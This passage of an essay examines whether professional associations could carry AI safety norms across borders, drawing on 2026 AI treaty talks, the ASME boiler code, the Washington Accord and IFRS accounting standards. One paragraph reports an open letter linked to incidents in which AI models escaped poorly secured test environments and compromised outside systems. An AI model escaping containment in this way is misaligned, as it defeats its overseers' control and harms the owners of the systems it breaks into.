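# Professional associations as carriers of AI safety norms across national borders

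## What professional associations do, and where AI treaties stand

A professional association sets standards for an occupation, and its members are either people who practise that occupation or national societies of them. Examples include the World Medical Association, which national medical associations founded in 1947, and the International Federation of Accountants. Such associations have spread rules of conduct among countries with opposed political systems, sometimes while the governments of those countries had no agreement with one another. Governments have spent several years trying to agree on rules for artificial intelligence but have agreed on little that is binding. This has led to interest in whether the people who build and test AI systems could spread safety rules across borders in a similar way.

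### Professions and their federations

A profession, in the usual sociological sense, is an occupation whose members go through long specialised training and accept a code of conduct. The occupation, or a regulator working with it, controls who may enter, and some body can discipline members who break the code. Surgery has all of these features. A surgeon needs a medical degree and a licence, and a regulator can end a surgeon's practice in the country by withdrawing the licence. A web developer may be as skilled, but anyone may take up the work, and a developer dismissed for carelessness can start at another firm.

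These features come in degrees, and different bodies often hold different ones. Gatekeeping means using control over something practitioners need, such as a degree, a licence, publication or membership, to enforce a rule. The body that writes a rule may have little of this power. In the United States, the American Medical Association writes the medical profession's best-known code of ethics, but state boards license doctors. The association is voluntary and many doctors do not belong to it, so expulsion would not by itself stop anyone from practising.

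Most international associations are federations of national societies, whose delegates meet every year or every few years to vote on codes and declarations. Each national society then decides whether to copy the text into its own rules, and a national regulator or parliament decides whether to give it legal force. The federation can publish, persuade, withhold recognition and, as a last resort, suspend or expel a society, but it cannot order one to do anything. A British or Canadian society answers mainly to its members. In China, an association usually needs a government or Communist Party body as its official sponsor, so its vote in a federation may reflect what that sponsor will allow.

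### Five routes across a border

A norm is a shared expectation about how practitioners ought to act, written down or not. Practitioners have carried norms from one country to another in five ways:

- An association certifies products or accredits degree programmes, and manufacturers and universities abroad meet its standard because buyers and employers look for the certificate.
- An association writes detailed rules, and states enact them as law.
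- Journal editors and conference organisers refuse work that breaks a rule, so researchers anywhere who want to publish there have to follow it.
- An association censures or expels a member, sometimes an entire national society, for breaking its code.
- Experts advise their own governments, often as part of what political scientists call an epistemic community, a cross-border network with shared beliefs about causes and shared policy aims.

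How much an association's norms affect behavior depends largely on who enforces them. A buyer who requires a certificate, or a court that applies an enacted rule, can penalize people who have never heard of the association. An editor's refusal hurts only those who need to publish, which includes most university scientists but excludes much of industry. Expulsion hurts a society as much as the society values its membership. Advisers have no penalty to apply, and ministers are free to ignore their advice.

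### Adoption, compliance and decoupling

Suppose an international federation of bridge inspectors tells its members to be thorough. That is a norm, but it is too vague for anyone to check whether members follow it. The federation then votes that two inspectors must examine each bridge separately and both sign the report. That is a standard, a norm precise enough for an outsider to check whether someone met it. One country's national society accepts the standard, and every city there prints a new form with two signature lines. In one city the second inspector examines the bridge, but in another the second inspector signs without visiting it.

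Both cities work under an adopted standard, meaning one that a national society, a regulator or a law has formally accepted. Only the city whose second inspector leaves the office is in compliance, meaning that its practice follows the norm. In the other, the organisation accepts the rule on paper but works as before, which is called decoupling. Someone who counted national adoptions, or even collected the forms, would see no difference between the two cities without checking the travel logs. The count can also miss compliance, since a city may have sent out two inspectors for decades even though its country's society voted against the standard.

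Four questions make it possible to compare cases as different as engineering degrees and psychiatric hospitals: who adopted the norm, whether practice changed, what the penalty was for violating it, and what the state wanted. The last question helps avoid crediting an association with a change that the government already wanted and might have made alone. If practice changed despite government opposition, the association's influence is much harder to doubt.

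Sociologists have an argument for expecting professional norms to spread, and an older one for doubting that they have spread when they appear to have. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell sought to explain why organisations in the same field become so alike. They called this convergence isomorphism and traced it to three pressures. Coercive pressure comes from the state and from other organisations on which a body depends. Mimetic pressure leads organisations to copy successful neighbours when nobody is sure what works. Normative pressure comes from professions. Universities teach the same methods to people who will work in many different places, professional networks pass new models between employers, and employers recruit from the same pool, so the people who reach senior posts tend to see problems similarly. DiMaggio and Powell predicted that the more an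 organisation's managers take part in trade and professional associations, the more it will come to resemble the rest of its field.

This mechanism is appealing here because it does not need a treaty. Engineers who learned the same method in Shanghai and Stuttgart will probably use it whether or not their governments are talking to each other. But DiMaggio and Powell offered hypotheses for others to test, and they wrote mainly about the form of organisations, such as their structures and policies, with less about the daily work inside them.

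In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained why an organisation's formal structure can differ from how it actually works. They argued that an organisation adopts the departments, procedures and job titles that its surroundings regard as proper, because these bring it legitimacy and money. Often the approved structure gets in the way of the work, so the organisation keeps both by separating them. It leaves its goals vague, avoids close inspection, and hands the work to professionals whom everyone agrees to trust. This complicates any hopeful reading of professional norms, since trust in professionals helps organisations escape inspection. A new rule is therefore most likely to be adopted but not followed where following it is expensive and outsiders cannot see the work, as is the case in much of AI development.

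### Why the question arises for AI

AI practitioners, the people who research, build, test or audit AI systems for a living, have far less control over who enters their field than doctors do, and no country requires a personal licence to train a model. Writers on AI policy have nonetheless looked to professional norms for some time. The Berkman Klein Center's *The Role of Professional Norms in AI Governance* introduces a conceptual framework by Urs Gasser and Carolyn Schmitt, two researchers at the Harvard centre. They concluded that professional norms "can only play a limited role" and are not a sufficient response. They also saw some promise in bottom-up norms, which might inform other ways of holding developers to account, but they did not measure how far any norm had changed practice. The case for returning to the subject in late 2026 rests more on how little governments have agreed on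 than on new evidence about professions.

The most advanced AI treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which commits parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. In the autumn of 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page listed 21 signatories, 20 states and the EU. Signing only signals intent, and a signatory is bound once it ratifies. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May 2026, and the Dutch database shows no other.

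The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, according to alainberset.ch, the website of the Council's Secretary General. The EU counts toward the five but is not a member state, so four more parties must ratify, including at least three member states. The convention then enters into force after a waiting period of at least three months, so even if all four ratified in December 2026, it would not take effect before April 2027.

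The convention also gives parties some choice in how they deal with private companies, which build nearly all frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors, while Ukraine chose to take "other appropriate measures". The EU will rely on its own AI Act, which already applied to companies operating there. The United States signed in September 2024 but has not ratified. China took no part in the negotiations.

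The United Nations has a forum with broader membership but less authority. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all member states, and a scientific panel of 40 experts. It set the Dialogue's first session for Geneva in July 2026. The Dialogue lets governments exchange experience and look for common ground on civilian uses of AI, but it has no power to adopt binding rules.

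Military uses are handled separately by the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, who have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. According to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules on a short timetable, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus. On 21 November 2026, they agreed to develop new rules within two years but left open whether those rules would be legally binding.

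According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), much of the dispute was over the word "negotiate". Russia would not accept it, and the parties settled on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The meeting's Swiss chair called the result a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters it was disappointing but could have been much worse. Some observers now want a process outside the convention. States used one for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and quickly got a strong treaty, though the United States, Russia and China have never joined it.

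In the United States, where most of the leading developers are, the government has chosen voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the companies agreed to put internal controls in place, have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to review the auditors' reports. Some of them were already doing parts of this. The commitment states that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time.

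Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no enforcement mechanism, as Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, written for the IAPP, itself an association of privacy professionals. Executives signed for their firms, and no professional body was a party. This matters particularly for the auditing clause, because companies seeking an AI audit have no profession to hire from that sets its own examinations and can discipline its members, as they do when they need their accounts audited.

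China is outside the accord, and its talks with the US have been limited. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* traces them from a single government meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which in mid-2026 was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The Geneva channel lapsed when the US administration changed. Trump and Xi revived the idea of a dialogue at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, though at first only the Chinese side announced it as a formal outcome. During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to create a channel for handling AI-related incidents. Within days, Rugaber and colleagues report, Trump was playing down any further cooperation: "I didn't want to do anything,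 because we're leading."

Rivalry is the obvious explanation for the slow progress. The Asia Society analysis adds a bureaucratic one, which it calls the expertise-authority gap. In both governments, the people who know how to test advanced models have little power to decide anything, and the officials with that power lack the expertise. The main American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, works with developers by voluntary agreement and cannot block a release. In April 2026, the White House removed the center's new head four days into the job because he had previously worked at Anthropic. Beijing also has no evaluator with clear authority. The analysis predicts a process of at least one to two years, leading to technical exchanges between expert bodies and some narrow confidence-building measures rather than a single arms-control treaty. If that forecast is right,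 practitioners will take part as their governments' experts, not as members of an independent profession.

On 13 October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter calling for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of serious incidents. They also wanted developers to isolate new models from outside networks at first, under independent oversight, and to start immediately without waiting for governments. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) links the letter to a series of incidents in which models escaped poorly secured test environments and compromised outside systems.

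So far the letter does poorly on the four questions. No national society or regulator has adopted its standards, and a developer who ignores them loses nothing. The signatories also do not speak for the whole field. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign and has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures. As for what states want, the EU's technology chief had said days before the letter that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue systems. The US government had only just stopped blocking US laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, early access to their models.

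## Certifying products and degrees: engineering

Engineers run two certification systems that work between rival countries, one for equipment and one for degrees. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a membership society based in New York, certifies companies that build boilers and pressure vessels, such as gas tanks and chemical reactors. The Washington Accord is an agreement among national engineering bodies to recognise one another's accredited degrees. Chinese and American organisations take part in both, and neither is based on a treaty.

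### How the boiler code became law

A boiler makes steam under pressure, and if its shell gives way, the escaping steam can flatten a building. Such explosions were common in the nineteenth century. *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, a Scientific American article from March 1881, reports that the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company recorded 170 in the United States in 1880, which killed 259 people and injured 555. The counts are rough, since ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* gives 159 explosions for the same year. *ASME's Impact on Global Safety*, a presentation by Hrubala as a governor of ASME, reports that about 1,200 people died in some 1,900 explosions between 1898 and 1903.

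On 20 March 1905, a boiler exploded at the Grover Shoe Factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. Another shoe factory in the state had an explosion in 1906, and the governor demanded action in his inaugural address. Massachusetts passed a boiler law in 1909 and Ohio drafted its own in 1911, according to ASME's history of its standards. Manufacturers who sold across state lines faced the prospect of different rules in every state.

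ASME began work on a single model code in 1911. Volunteer engineers drafted it, and the society published it in 1915 as a book of 114 small pages. Volunteers still write the code, which has grown to 32 books and more than 20,000 pages. It sets minimum requirements for materials, design, welding, inspection and testing. These are standards in the strict sense, because an inspector can measure the thickness of a plate or X-ray a weld and decide whether it passes.

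ASME could not make anyone follow the code, so its spread depended on legislatures and regulators. From October 1916 the society had a separate committee of officials from states and cities that had adopted the code or were about to. In 1919 Ohio's chief inspector began to organise his counterparts elsewhere into the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, whose members are the officials who enforce boiler laws. At its first general meeting, in 1921, the Board set out to establish one code, one stamp, and one standard for qualifying inspectors. By 1970, 42 states had adopted the rules for power boilers and 24 the rules for pressure vessels. Today 49 states and every Canadian province have enacted parts of the code, according to ASME.

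### How a manufacturer earns the stamp

The stamp is a mark on the finished boiler or vessel which tells a buyer or a safety official that the manufacturer built it to the code and that an independent inspector checked the work. ASME has certified manufacturers since 1916. The process now runs as follows:

1. The manufacturer writes a quality-control manual that sets out how its staff will choose materials, weld and test. It also hires an authorised inspection agency, often an insurance company.
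2. Three to four weeks before the audit, the agency's inspectors check whether the factory is following its manual, according to the instructions that TÜV NORD, a German inspection company, gives to applicants.
3. The agency and ASME audit the factory together. In its guide for review teams, ASME instructs them to examine both the manual and its implementation.
4. If the factory passes, ASME issues a certificate and lets the manufacturer use its mark. The manufacturer can then apply to the National Board for permission to register its products.
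5. An inspector commissioned by the National Board checks each boiler or vessel as the factory builds it. The manufacturer applies the stamp once the inspector accepts the work, and files a report on the item with the National Board.

This design makes decoupling hard. A company can write an impressive manual and ignore it, but an outsider still has to accept each product. According to Pastor's *Conformity Assessment*, presented to a US–China oil and gas forum, even the 1914 code gave the buyer's inspector free entry to the factory during the work. Insurers later took over much of the inspection, and they have a financial reason to be strict because they pay when a boiler they cover explodes.

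Decoupling is still possible when buyers skip the stamp. Some order equipment built "in accordance with" the code but without certification, often to save money. Pastor warned that nobody independent has checked the fabrication of such equipment, and that the manufacturer may have followed the code for only part of the work. He also reported that audits of certified companies regularly find deficiencies, although the companies have months to prepare. Pastor chaired ASME's pressure technology board and worked for Hartford, which sells inspections, so he had an interest in buyers insisting on the stamp. His point about deficiencies goes somewhat against that interest, because it shows that certification does not guarantee good practice between audits.

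### How the stamp crossed borders

For more than half a century, ASME did not let manufacturers outside the United States and Canada use its stamp. A French company could follow every rule in the code and still not get the mark that many American states and industrial buyers required. In 1970 the US Department of Justice sued ASME and the National Board under antitrust law. Its complaint, *United States of America v. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc* (1970), alleged that the two had conspired since at least 1949 to keep qualified foreign products out of the American market.

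The complaint also said that in 1969, seven of the nine people on the executive committee of the boiler committee, which ran the code, worked for American boiler makers, their suppliers or insurers that did business with them. Industry experts knew the technology best, but they also stood to gain if foreign competitors stayed out. Volunteers' ties to industry also led to *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc v. Hydrolevel Corporation*, in which the Supreme Court later held ASME liable for its volunteers' misuse of their position.

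ASME and the National Board settled without admitting the allegations. Under the court's order in *United States v. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc* (1972), they had to certify foreign manufacturers on equal terms. Audits of foreign plants had to follow the same standards and cost the same per hour as audits of American plants. The National Board had to commission inspectors regardless of citizenship. Both bodies had to give written reasons when they rejected a foreign applicant. Manufacturers still had to file their reports in English and in American units.

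The stamp then spread quickly. Hrubala records the first certificate outside North America in France in 1972, followed by the United Kingdom in 1973, India in 1980 and China in 1985. By April 2025, ASME (2025) counted 6,982 certified companies in 81 countries, and about 60 percent of its certifications were outside the United States. At the end of 2014, according to Hrubala, 44 percent of certified boiler and pressure vessel manufacturers were in the United States, 27 percent in Asia, with no separate figure for China, and 15 percent in Europe.

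ASME is less consistent about how many countries use the code. It reported more than 100 (ASME, 2024) and, a year later, about 80. The number of certified companies barely changed in that time, so ASME probably changed how it counts countries. "Use" can also mean several things. India, Nigeria, South Africa and Colombia refer to the code in their national regulations, while in other countries it may matter only to exporters.

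Many European manufacturers design pressure equipment to ASME's code, even though an ASME certificate does not qualify it for the CE mark, the sign of conformity required for sale in the European Union. According to slides published by the National Board, the code's share is 80 percent in Italy and 50 percent in Spain, but only 10 percent in Germany, where engineers mostly use a German code.

Chinese manufacturers need ASME's certificate mainly for exports, because China has its own licensing system for pressure equipment sold at home. Newswise's *U.S. and China Cooperate on Boiler Certification Program* reported that in the 1990s ASME and China's Ministry of Labour, which then regulated boilers, agreed to assess manufacturers jointly. The joint reviews have continued even though relations between the two governments have become much worse. In December 2025, a hydrogen equipment company announced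 that it had passed a two-day ASME renewal audit. The company belongs to China Shipbuilding Group, the state-owned group that builds warships for the Chinese navy. The headline of its announcement, *Peri Hydrogen Successfully Passes the Joint Review for ASME U Certificate Renewal* (2025), also includes the phrase "international market access".

To increase competition and lower prices at home, American antitrust lawyers made ASME open its certification to foreign manufacturers, who sought it because they wanted to sell their products. ASME's safety rules therefore spread abroad through trade, although ASME had not set out to spread them.

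### What the code did for safety

Boiler explosions became much rarer in the twentieth century, and ASME describes the safety record of equipment built to its code as "outstanding". It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the code, because several other things were changing at the same time.

Boilers had improved before anyone drafted the code. Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* dates the replacement of wrought iron by steel plates in boiler drums to before 1900. Insurance inspection also predated the code. Hartford was founded in 1866, and its "Hartford Standards" soon became the usual specifications for designing and maintaining boilers, according to *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler*, written by its parent company, Munich Re. The American Boiler Manufacturers Association adopted the standards as well. Factories were also starting to buy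 electricity from power stations, which left fewer boilers next to workers.

The death figures are consistent with this. The 1,200 deaths between 1898 and 1903 average 200 to 240 a year, slightly fewer than Hartford's 259 for 1880, although American industry used far more steam power in the later period. Different people made the two counts, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the risk per boiler was probably falling well before 1915.

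The history of steamboats comes closest to separating the effect of boiler rules from that of other causes. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, studied boiler safety on the rivers of the American West. They found that an 1852 federal law sharply reduced explosions at first, while an 1838 law did not. They also found that travel had been getting steadily safer per passenger-mile from the beginning. In their view, the government may have done more for safety by funding and publishing research on boilers than by regulating them.

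No published study appears to have isolated the effect of the ASME code in the same way. Such a study should be possible, since states adopted the code in different years and a researcher could compare their accident records before and after adoption. Without one, the most defensible claim is that insurers and good manufacturers already knew how to build a safe boiler, and that the code helped make their practice uniform, gave inspectors definite requirements to check, and let states impose those requirements on manufacturers who would otherwise have ignored them.

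### How the Washington Accord works

Engineering degrees raise a similar problem of trust. An employer in Australia cannot easily tell whether a degree from Malaysia covered the right material. National bodies accredit degree programmes in their own countries, but until the late 1980s graduates who moved abroad often had to prove the value of their degrees again.

In 1989, engineering bodies from Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the Washington Accord. Each still accredits programmes at home. In the United States, ABET does this by sending teams of engineers and academics to universities. The other signatories review ABET instead of inspecting those universities again. Their reviewers read its criteria, watch its teams at work and report on whether its decisions meet a comparable standard. The signatories admit a new body as a full signatory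 only after a provisional period, and they review full signatories again about every six years.

Once a body is a full signatory to the Accord, the other signatories treat the degrees it accredits as "substantially equivalent" to their own. This mutual recognition covers only programmes that a signatory accredits within its own jurisdiction. For instance, ASME leads ABET's work on mechanical engineering degrees in 29 countries, but the Accord does not cover the ABET-accredited programmes outside the United States. Recognition also does not give graduates a licence to practise, which is still up to national or state regulators.

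The signatories compare their criteria against a shared list of graduate attributes, which they last revised in 2021. The eleven attributes are engineering knowledge, problem analysis, design, investigation, use of tools, understanding of engineering's effects on the world, ethics, teamwork, communication, project management and finance, and lifelong learning. Under the ethics attribute, graduates should apply ethical principles, commit to professional ethics and the norms of engineering practice, and keep to relevant national and international law. Each country turns the list into its own requirements. Universities have no good way to test commitment, though they can test whether a student can work through an ethical dilemma on paper.

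The February 2025 version of the *Signatories* page of the International Engineering Alliance, the umbrella organisation for the Accord and related agreements, lists 25 full signatories.

| Joined | Full signatories |
|---|---|
| 1989 | Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, United Kingdom, United States |
| 1995–1999 | Hong Kong, South Africa |
| 2005–2009 | Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan (as Chinese Taipei), Malaysia |
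| 2011–2014 | Turkey, Russia, India, Sri Lanka |
| 2016–2018 | China, Pakistan, Peru |
| 2020–2023 | Costa Rica, Indonesia, Mexico, Bangladesh, Philippines |

Seven more countries were provisional signatories by March 2026, according to *Washington Accord (credentials)*: Chile, Kenya, Mauritius, Myanmar, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and Thailand.

The Washington Accord has members that few treaties could have brought together. China and Taiwan are both full signatories, partly because the members are engineering bodies, so nobody has to settle whether Taiwan is a state. India and Pakistan also belong. Russia, represented by its Association for Engineering Education since 2012, was still listed in February 2025, three years after it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

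China became a full signatory of the Washington Accord on 2 June 2016 in Kuala Lumpur. Its representative is the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), a state-backed federation of scientific societies that has since taken action against NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in a dispute over sanctions. CAST accredits degrees through a member organisation, the China Engineering Education Accreditation Association, set up in 2015. Its stated aims, according to the profile *China Association for Science and Technology*, include meeting the needs of government, industry and society and making Chinese engineering education more internationally competitive. The announcement reproduced in Agriculture XPRT's *CAST admitted as a Signatory body of the Washington Accord* also presented membership as a way to improve engineering education in China.

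Engineers Australia, the Australian signatory, told holders of accredited Chinese degrees completed in or after 2016 that they could apply for membership and have their skills assessed for migration through the same route as other accredited graduates. The degree must be on the Chinese accreditor's list, which leaves out most of China's engineering programmes.

### Does accreditation change teaching?

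The main evidence comes from the United States, where ABET adopted Engineering Criteria 2000 (EC2000) in 1996. Accreditors had previously checked inputs, such as how many hours of each subject a programme taught. Under EC2000, programmes had to show what their students could do by graduation. The required outcomes included technical skills, teamwork, communication and an understanding of how engineering affects society, and they overlap substantially with the Accord's graduate attributes. ABET began to apply the criteria in 1998 and made them mandatory in 2001.

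ABET then commissioned researchers at Pennsylvania State University to find out whether the change had worked. *Engineering Change* (Lattuca, Terenzini and Volkwein, 2006) compared people who graduated in 1994, before the reform, with those who graduated in 2004. The study covered 203 programmes at 40 institutions and drew on more than 140 programme chairs, 1,200 faculty members, 5,400 graduates of 1994 and 4,300 graduates of 2004 (Volkwein, Lattuca and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Professional Accreditation on Student Experiences and Learning Outcomes*). The researchers tracked ABET's eleven outcomes and added a twelfth, the ability to manage a project, because the literature on engineering education often mentioned it (Peterson, 2024, *A longitudial study of the ABET outcomes based accreditation model*).

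*Panel Session* (2006) reported that the 2004 graduates rated their abilities higher on nine measures of learning, and linked these gains to changes in curricula, teaching methods, faculty culture and what students did during their degrees. Employers also considered the 2004 graduates better prepared on several indicators, particularly the outcomes in the new criteria. ASEE Prism (2016), the magazine of the American Society for Engineering Education, called the reform's impact substantial and credited it with introducing capstone courses, in which final-year students complete a large design project.

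These results have limitations. The graduates rated themselves, and the class of 1994 had to remember how capable they had been about ten years earlier. Every American programme came under the new criteria, so the researchers had no unaffected universities for comparison. Computers and the internet changed engineering education over the same decade, and employers were asking for better communicators regardless of ABET. ABET paid for the study, and its executive director, George Peterson, co-wrote *The Changing Face of Engineering Education* (2006) with the research team. The curriculum changes reported by faculty and programme chairs are probably firmer evidence than the graduates' ratings, because people can describe what they teach more reliably than how capable they used to be.

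Accreditors ask universities to show continuous improvement, but some universities may be producing the evidence without improving. *Impact Evaluations of Engineering Programs Using ABET Student Outcomes* reports that programmes around the world collect data on student outcomes for their accreditors but rarely use several years of it to test whether a change in teaching helped, because the data are usually too inaccurate and lack the statistical power.

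Nothing comparable in scale seems to exist for China or the other later signatories. Their accreditors had to adopt outcome-based criteria, and foreign reviewers checked that they did by watching them work. It is not known whether students in Xi'an or Lima learned more as a result, or learned anything different about ethics. Universities that volunteer for accreditation are also likely to have been trying to improve already, so a simple comparison with other universities would be misleading.

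### Why rivals joined, and where both systems stop

States on opposed sides accepted both systems because they gained something and gave up little. An ASME certificate helps a Chinese factory sell abroad, an Accord degree helps a Chinese graduate work abroad, and neither system required Beijing or Washington to make a concession to the other. The penalties also fall on companies and universities instead of governments. A factory that fails its audit loses the stamp and can no longer supply customers or satisfy regulators that require one. When a programme loses accreditation, its future graduates find it harder to work overseas. These penalties are weak for companies that sell only at home and engineers who never plan to leave, unless domestic law adds its own.

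AI certification depends partly on whether companies gain by following the rules. A sound pressure vessel costs more to build than a poor one, but buyers will pay for it and insurers will check it. Customers would not give the same support to a rule that asked an AI company to delay a profitable model. AI certificates already exist, but they have little of the legal backing that state boiler laws gave to the ASME stamp. Inspectors would also need something to check that is as definite as the thickness of a plate.

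Both systems set standards for how well people build or teach, but they do not restrict what engineers may build. The same code covers a vessel for a hospital and one for a weapons plant. The code and its stamp deal mainly with construction, so whether the owner later runs the boiler safely depends on local inspectors and operators.

The Accord has even less to do with conduct, because it covers only degree programmes. For working engineers, the International Engineering Alliance's separate *International Professional Engineer's Agreement* sets a common standard for national registers. To join a register, applicants need a degree at the Accord's level, proof that they can practise independently and a minimum period of experience. Each country handles discipline after registration. An engineer with an accredited degree who signs off on an unsafe design may face action from an employer, licensing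 board or court at home, but the other signatories will still recognise the degree.

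## Writing rules that states then make law: accounting

American states and Canadian provinces enacted a boiler code that volunteer engineers had written. Accountants achieved something similar on a far larger scale. In 1973 a few national accountancy bodies set up a committee in London to write common rules for company accounts. Most governments now require listed companies to follow the rules that grew out of its work, although those governments did not negotiate them. Researchers have been able to test whether the rules changed anything because stock market data show in detail how investors react.

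### From a committee of accountants to a private standard-setter

A company's reported profit depends on how its accountants answer questions such as when a sale counts as income and how fast a machine loses value. Countries' rules on these questions used to differ greatly. When the German carmaker Daimler-Benz listed its shares in New York in 1993, it had to restate its results under American rules. A profit of 615 million Deutschmarks under German rules became a loss of more than 1.8 billion.

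Accountancy bodies from ten countries founded the International Accounting Standards Committee (IASC) to narrow the differences between national accounting rules. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, Japan, Mexico, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each body promised to use its "best endeavours" to get companies at home to follow the committee's standards. In most of these countries, a statute or a separate national board determined the content of accounts, so the accountants could not deliver what they had promised. The committee also avoided quarrels by permitting two or more treatments of the same item, so a company could often meet an international standard without changing much.

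Stock-market regulators wanted one set of rules that they could accept from foreign companies, and during the 1990s the IASC removed many of the options in its standards to satisfy them. In 2001 the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) replaced it. The IASB's members are experts appointed by the trustees of a private foundation, now called the IFRS Foundation, and national accountancy bodies no longer have seats by right. The trustees answer to a Monitoring Board of public authorities, according to the IFRS Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The board's new standards are called International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS). Most governments that now require the standards adopted them after the profession had given up direct control.

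The European Union made the largest commitment. A 2002 regulation required most companies with publicly traded shares to use IFRS in their consolidated accounts for financial years starting on or after 1 January 2005. Consolidated accounts treat a parent company and its subsidiaries as one business. The regulation also required member states to ensure that companies complied, but let them decide how.

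The IFRS Foundation profiles 170 jurisdictions, more than 140 of which now require companies to apply its accounting standards, according to its *Use of IFRS Standards by jurisdiction* page. The Foundation's *Analysis of the IFRS jurisdiction profiles* (2018) reports that, as of April 2018, 144 of 166 jurisdictions required the standards for all or most listed companies and financial institutions, and another 12, including Japan and Switzerland, permitted them. The remaining ten included China, India and the United States.

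Two years earlier, the IFRS Foundation's *The Global Financial Reporting Language* (2016) listed 119 of 143 jurisdictions as requiring IFRS. The number requiring it then rose by 25, but the number not requiring it fell only from 24 to 22. Most of the apparent growth probably came from the Foundation profiling more places. The profiles also measure only adoption.

### Why governments took rules they had not negotiated

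Governments wanted foreign capital, and an investor in London who cannot read a Brazilian company's accounts will either stay away or demand a higher return. Good accounting standards are also expensive to write and update, and the IFRS Foundation offers governments what it calls an "off-the-shelf" solution. The Foundation is promoting its own product, but a small country with few specialists does save money by using it.

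Europe had a further motive. In the 1990s its largest companies were turning to American accounting rules to raise money in New York, and European governments had no say over those rules. The international standards gave them a single set of rules for the whole EU market without having to accept the American ones or negotiate their own.

Poorer countries faced pressure from lenders. After the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund began to publish reports on how far countries observed international standards. For accounting, the Bank assessed countries against the IASC's standards and the international auditing standards. Some Bank and IMF lending programmes included accounting reform, so a finance ministry that needed a loan had little reason to defend its national accounting rules.

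The large audit networks, today Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, pushed in the same direction. Shared rules let a network train staff once, move them between countries and audit a multinational's subsidiaries more cheaply. Audit firms also help to fund the Foundation. This is the normative pressure that DiMaggio and Powell described, combined with a commercial interest. The networks also had offices in nearly every capital where a government was choosing its standards.

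A government that adopts the standards but can refuse later ones also gives up much less sovereignty than one that ratifies a treaty. In the EU, the European Commission has to endorse each new standard, and in 2004, after banks objected, it left out parts of the standard on financial instruments.

### What happened when IFRS became compulsory

Researchers have mostly measured the effect of IFRS through market liquidity, which is how easily and cheaply investors can trade a share. A dealer offers to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, and the difference is the bid-ask spread. Dealers widen the spread when they fear that the other side knows something about the company that they do not, so the spread should narrow if better accounts make more of that information public.

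There were good reasons to expect little change from adopting IFRS. Accounting standards leave managers much discretion, and new standards do not alter their reasons for making results look better. Britain, the Netherlands and Norway already had standards close to IFRS.

*Mandatory IFRS Reporting Around the World* (Daske, Hail and colleagues, 2008) compared more than 3,100 companies in 26 countries that had to switch to IFRS with companies elsewhere that did not, using data from 2001 to 2005. Liquidity improved by about 3 to 6 percent on most measures. Bid-ask spreads, for instance, fell by 0.12 percentage points, about 6 percent of the median spread before the switch. The effect of trades on prices did not change significantly. The gains appeared only in countries with strict enforcement and strong incentives for companies to be open.

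Some companies had adopted IFRS voluntarily years earlier, so their accounts barely changed when the standards became compulsory. The liquidity of their shares still rose, and by more than that of companies that had to switch. Daske and colleagues suggested that several countries had tightened enforcement at the same time, which would affect both groups, and warned against crediting the gains mainly to IFRS.

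### Separating the standard from its enforcement

Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2013) tested that suggestion in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement*. They considered four explanations for the gains. The new standards might have produced them directly. The standards might have worked only where courts and regulators were already strong. The gains might have come from the standards combined with stronger enforcement, which countries introduced to support the switch. Or they might have come from other reforms that happened to arrive at the same time, such as the EU's new rules on insider trading.

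To tell these apart, the researchers surveyed securities regulators and specialists at PricewaterhouseCoopers about when each country had tightened enforcement, and checked their answers against public records. They found five European countries that had made substantial changes alongside the switch to IFRS: Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. Norway is outside the EU but follows its financial market rules. In all five, officials or a review panel had begun to select companies' accounts for examination without waiting for a complaint.

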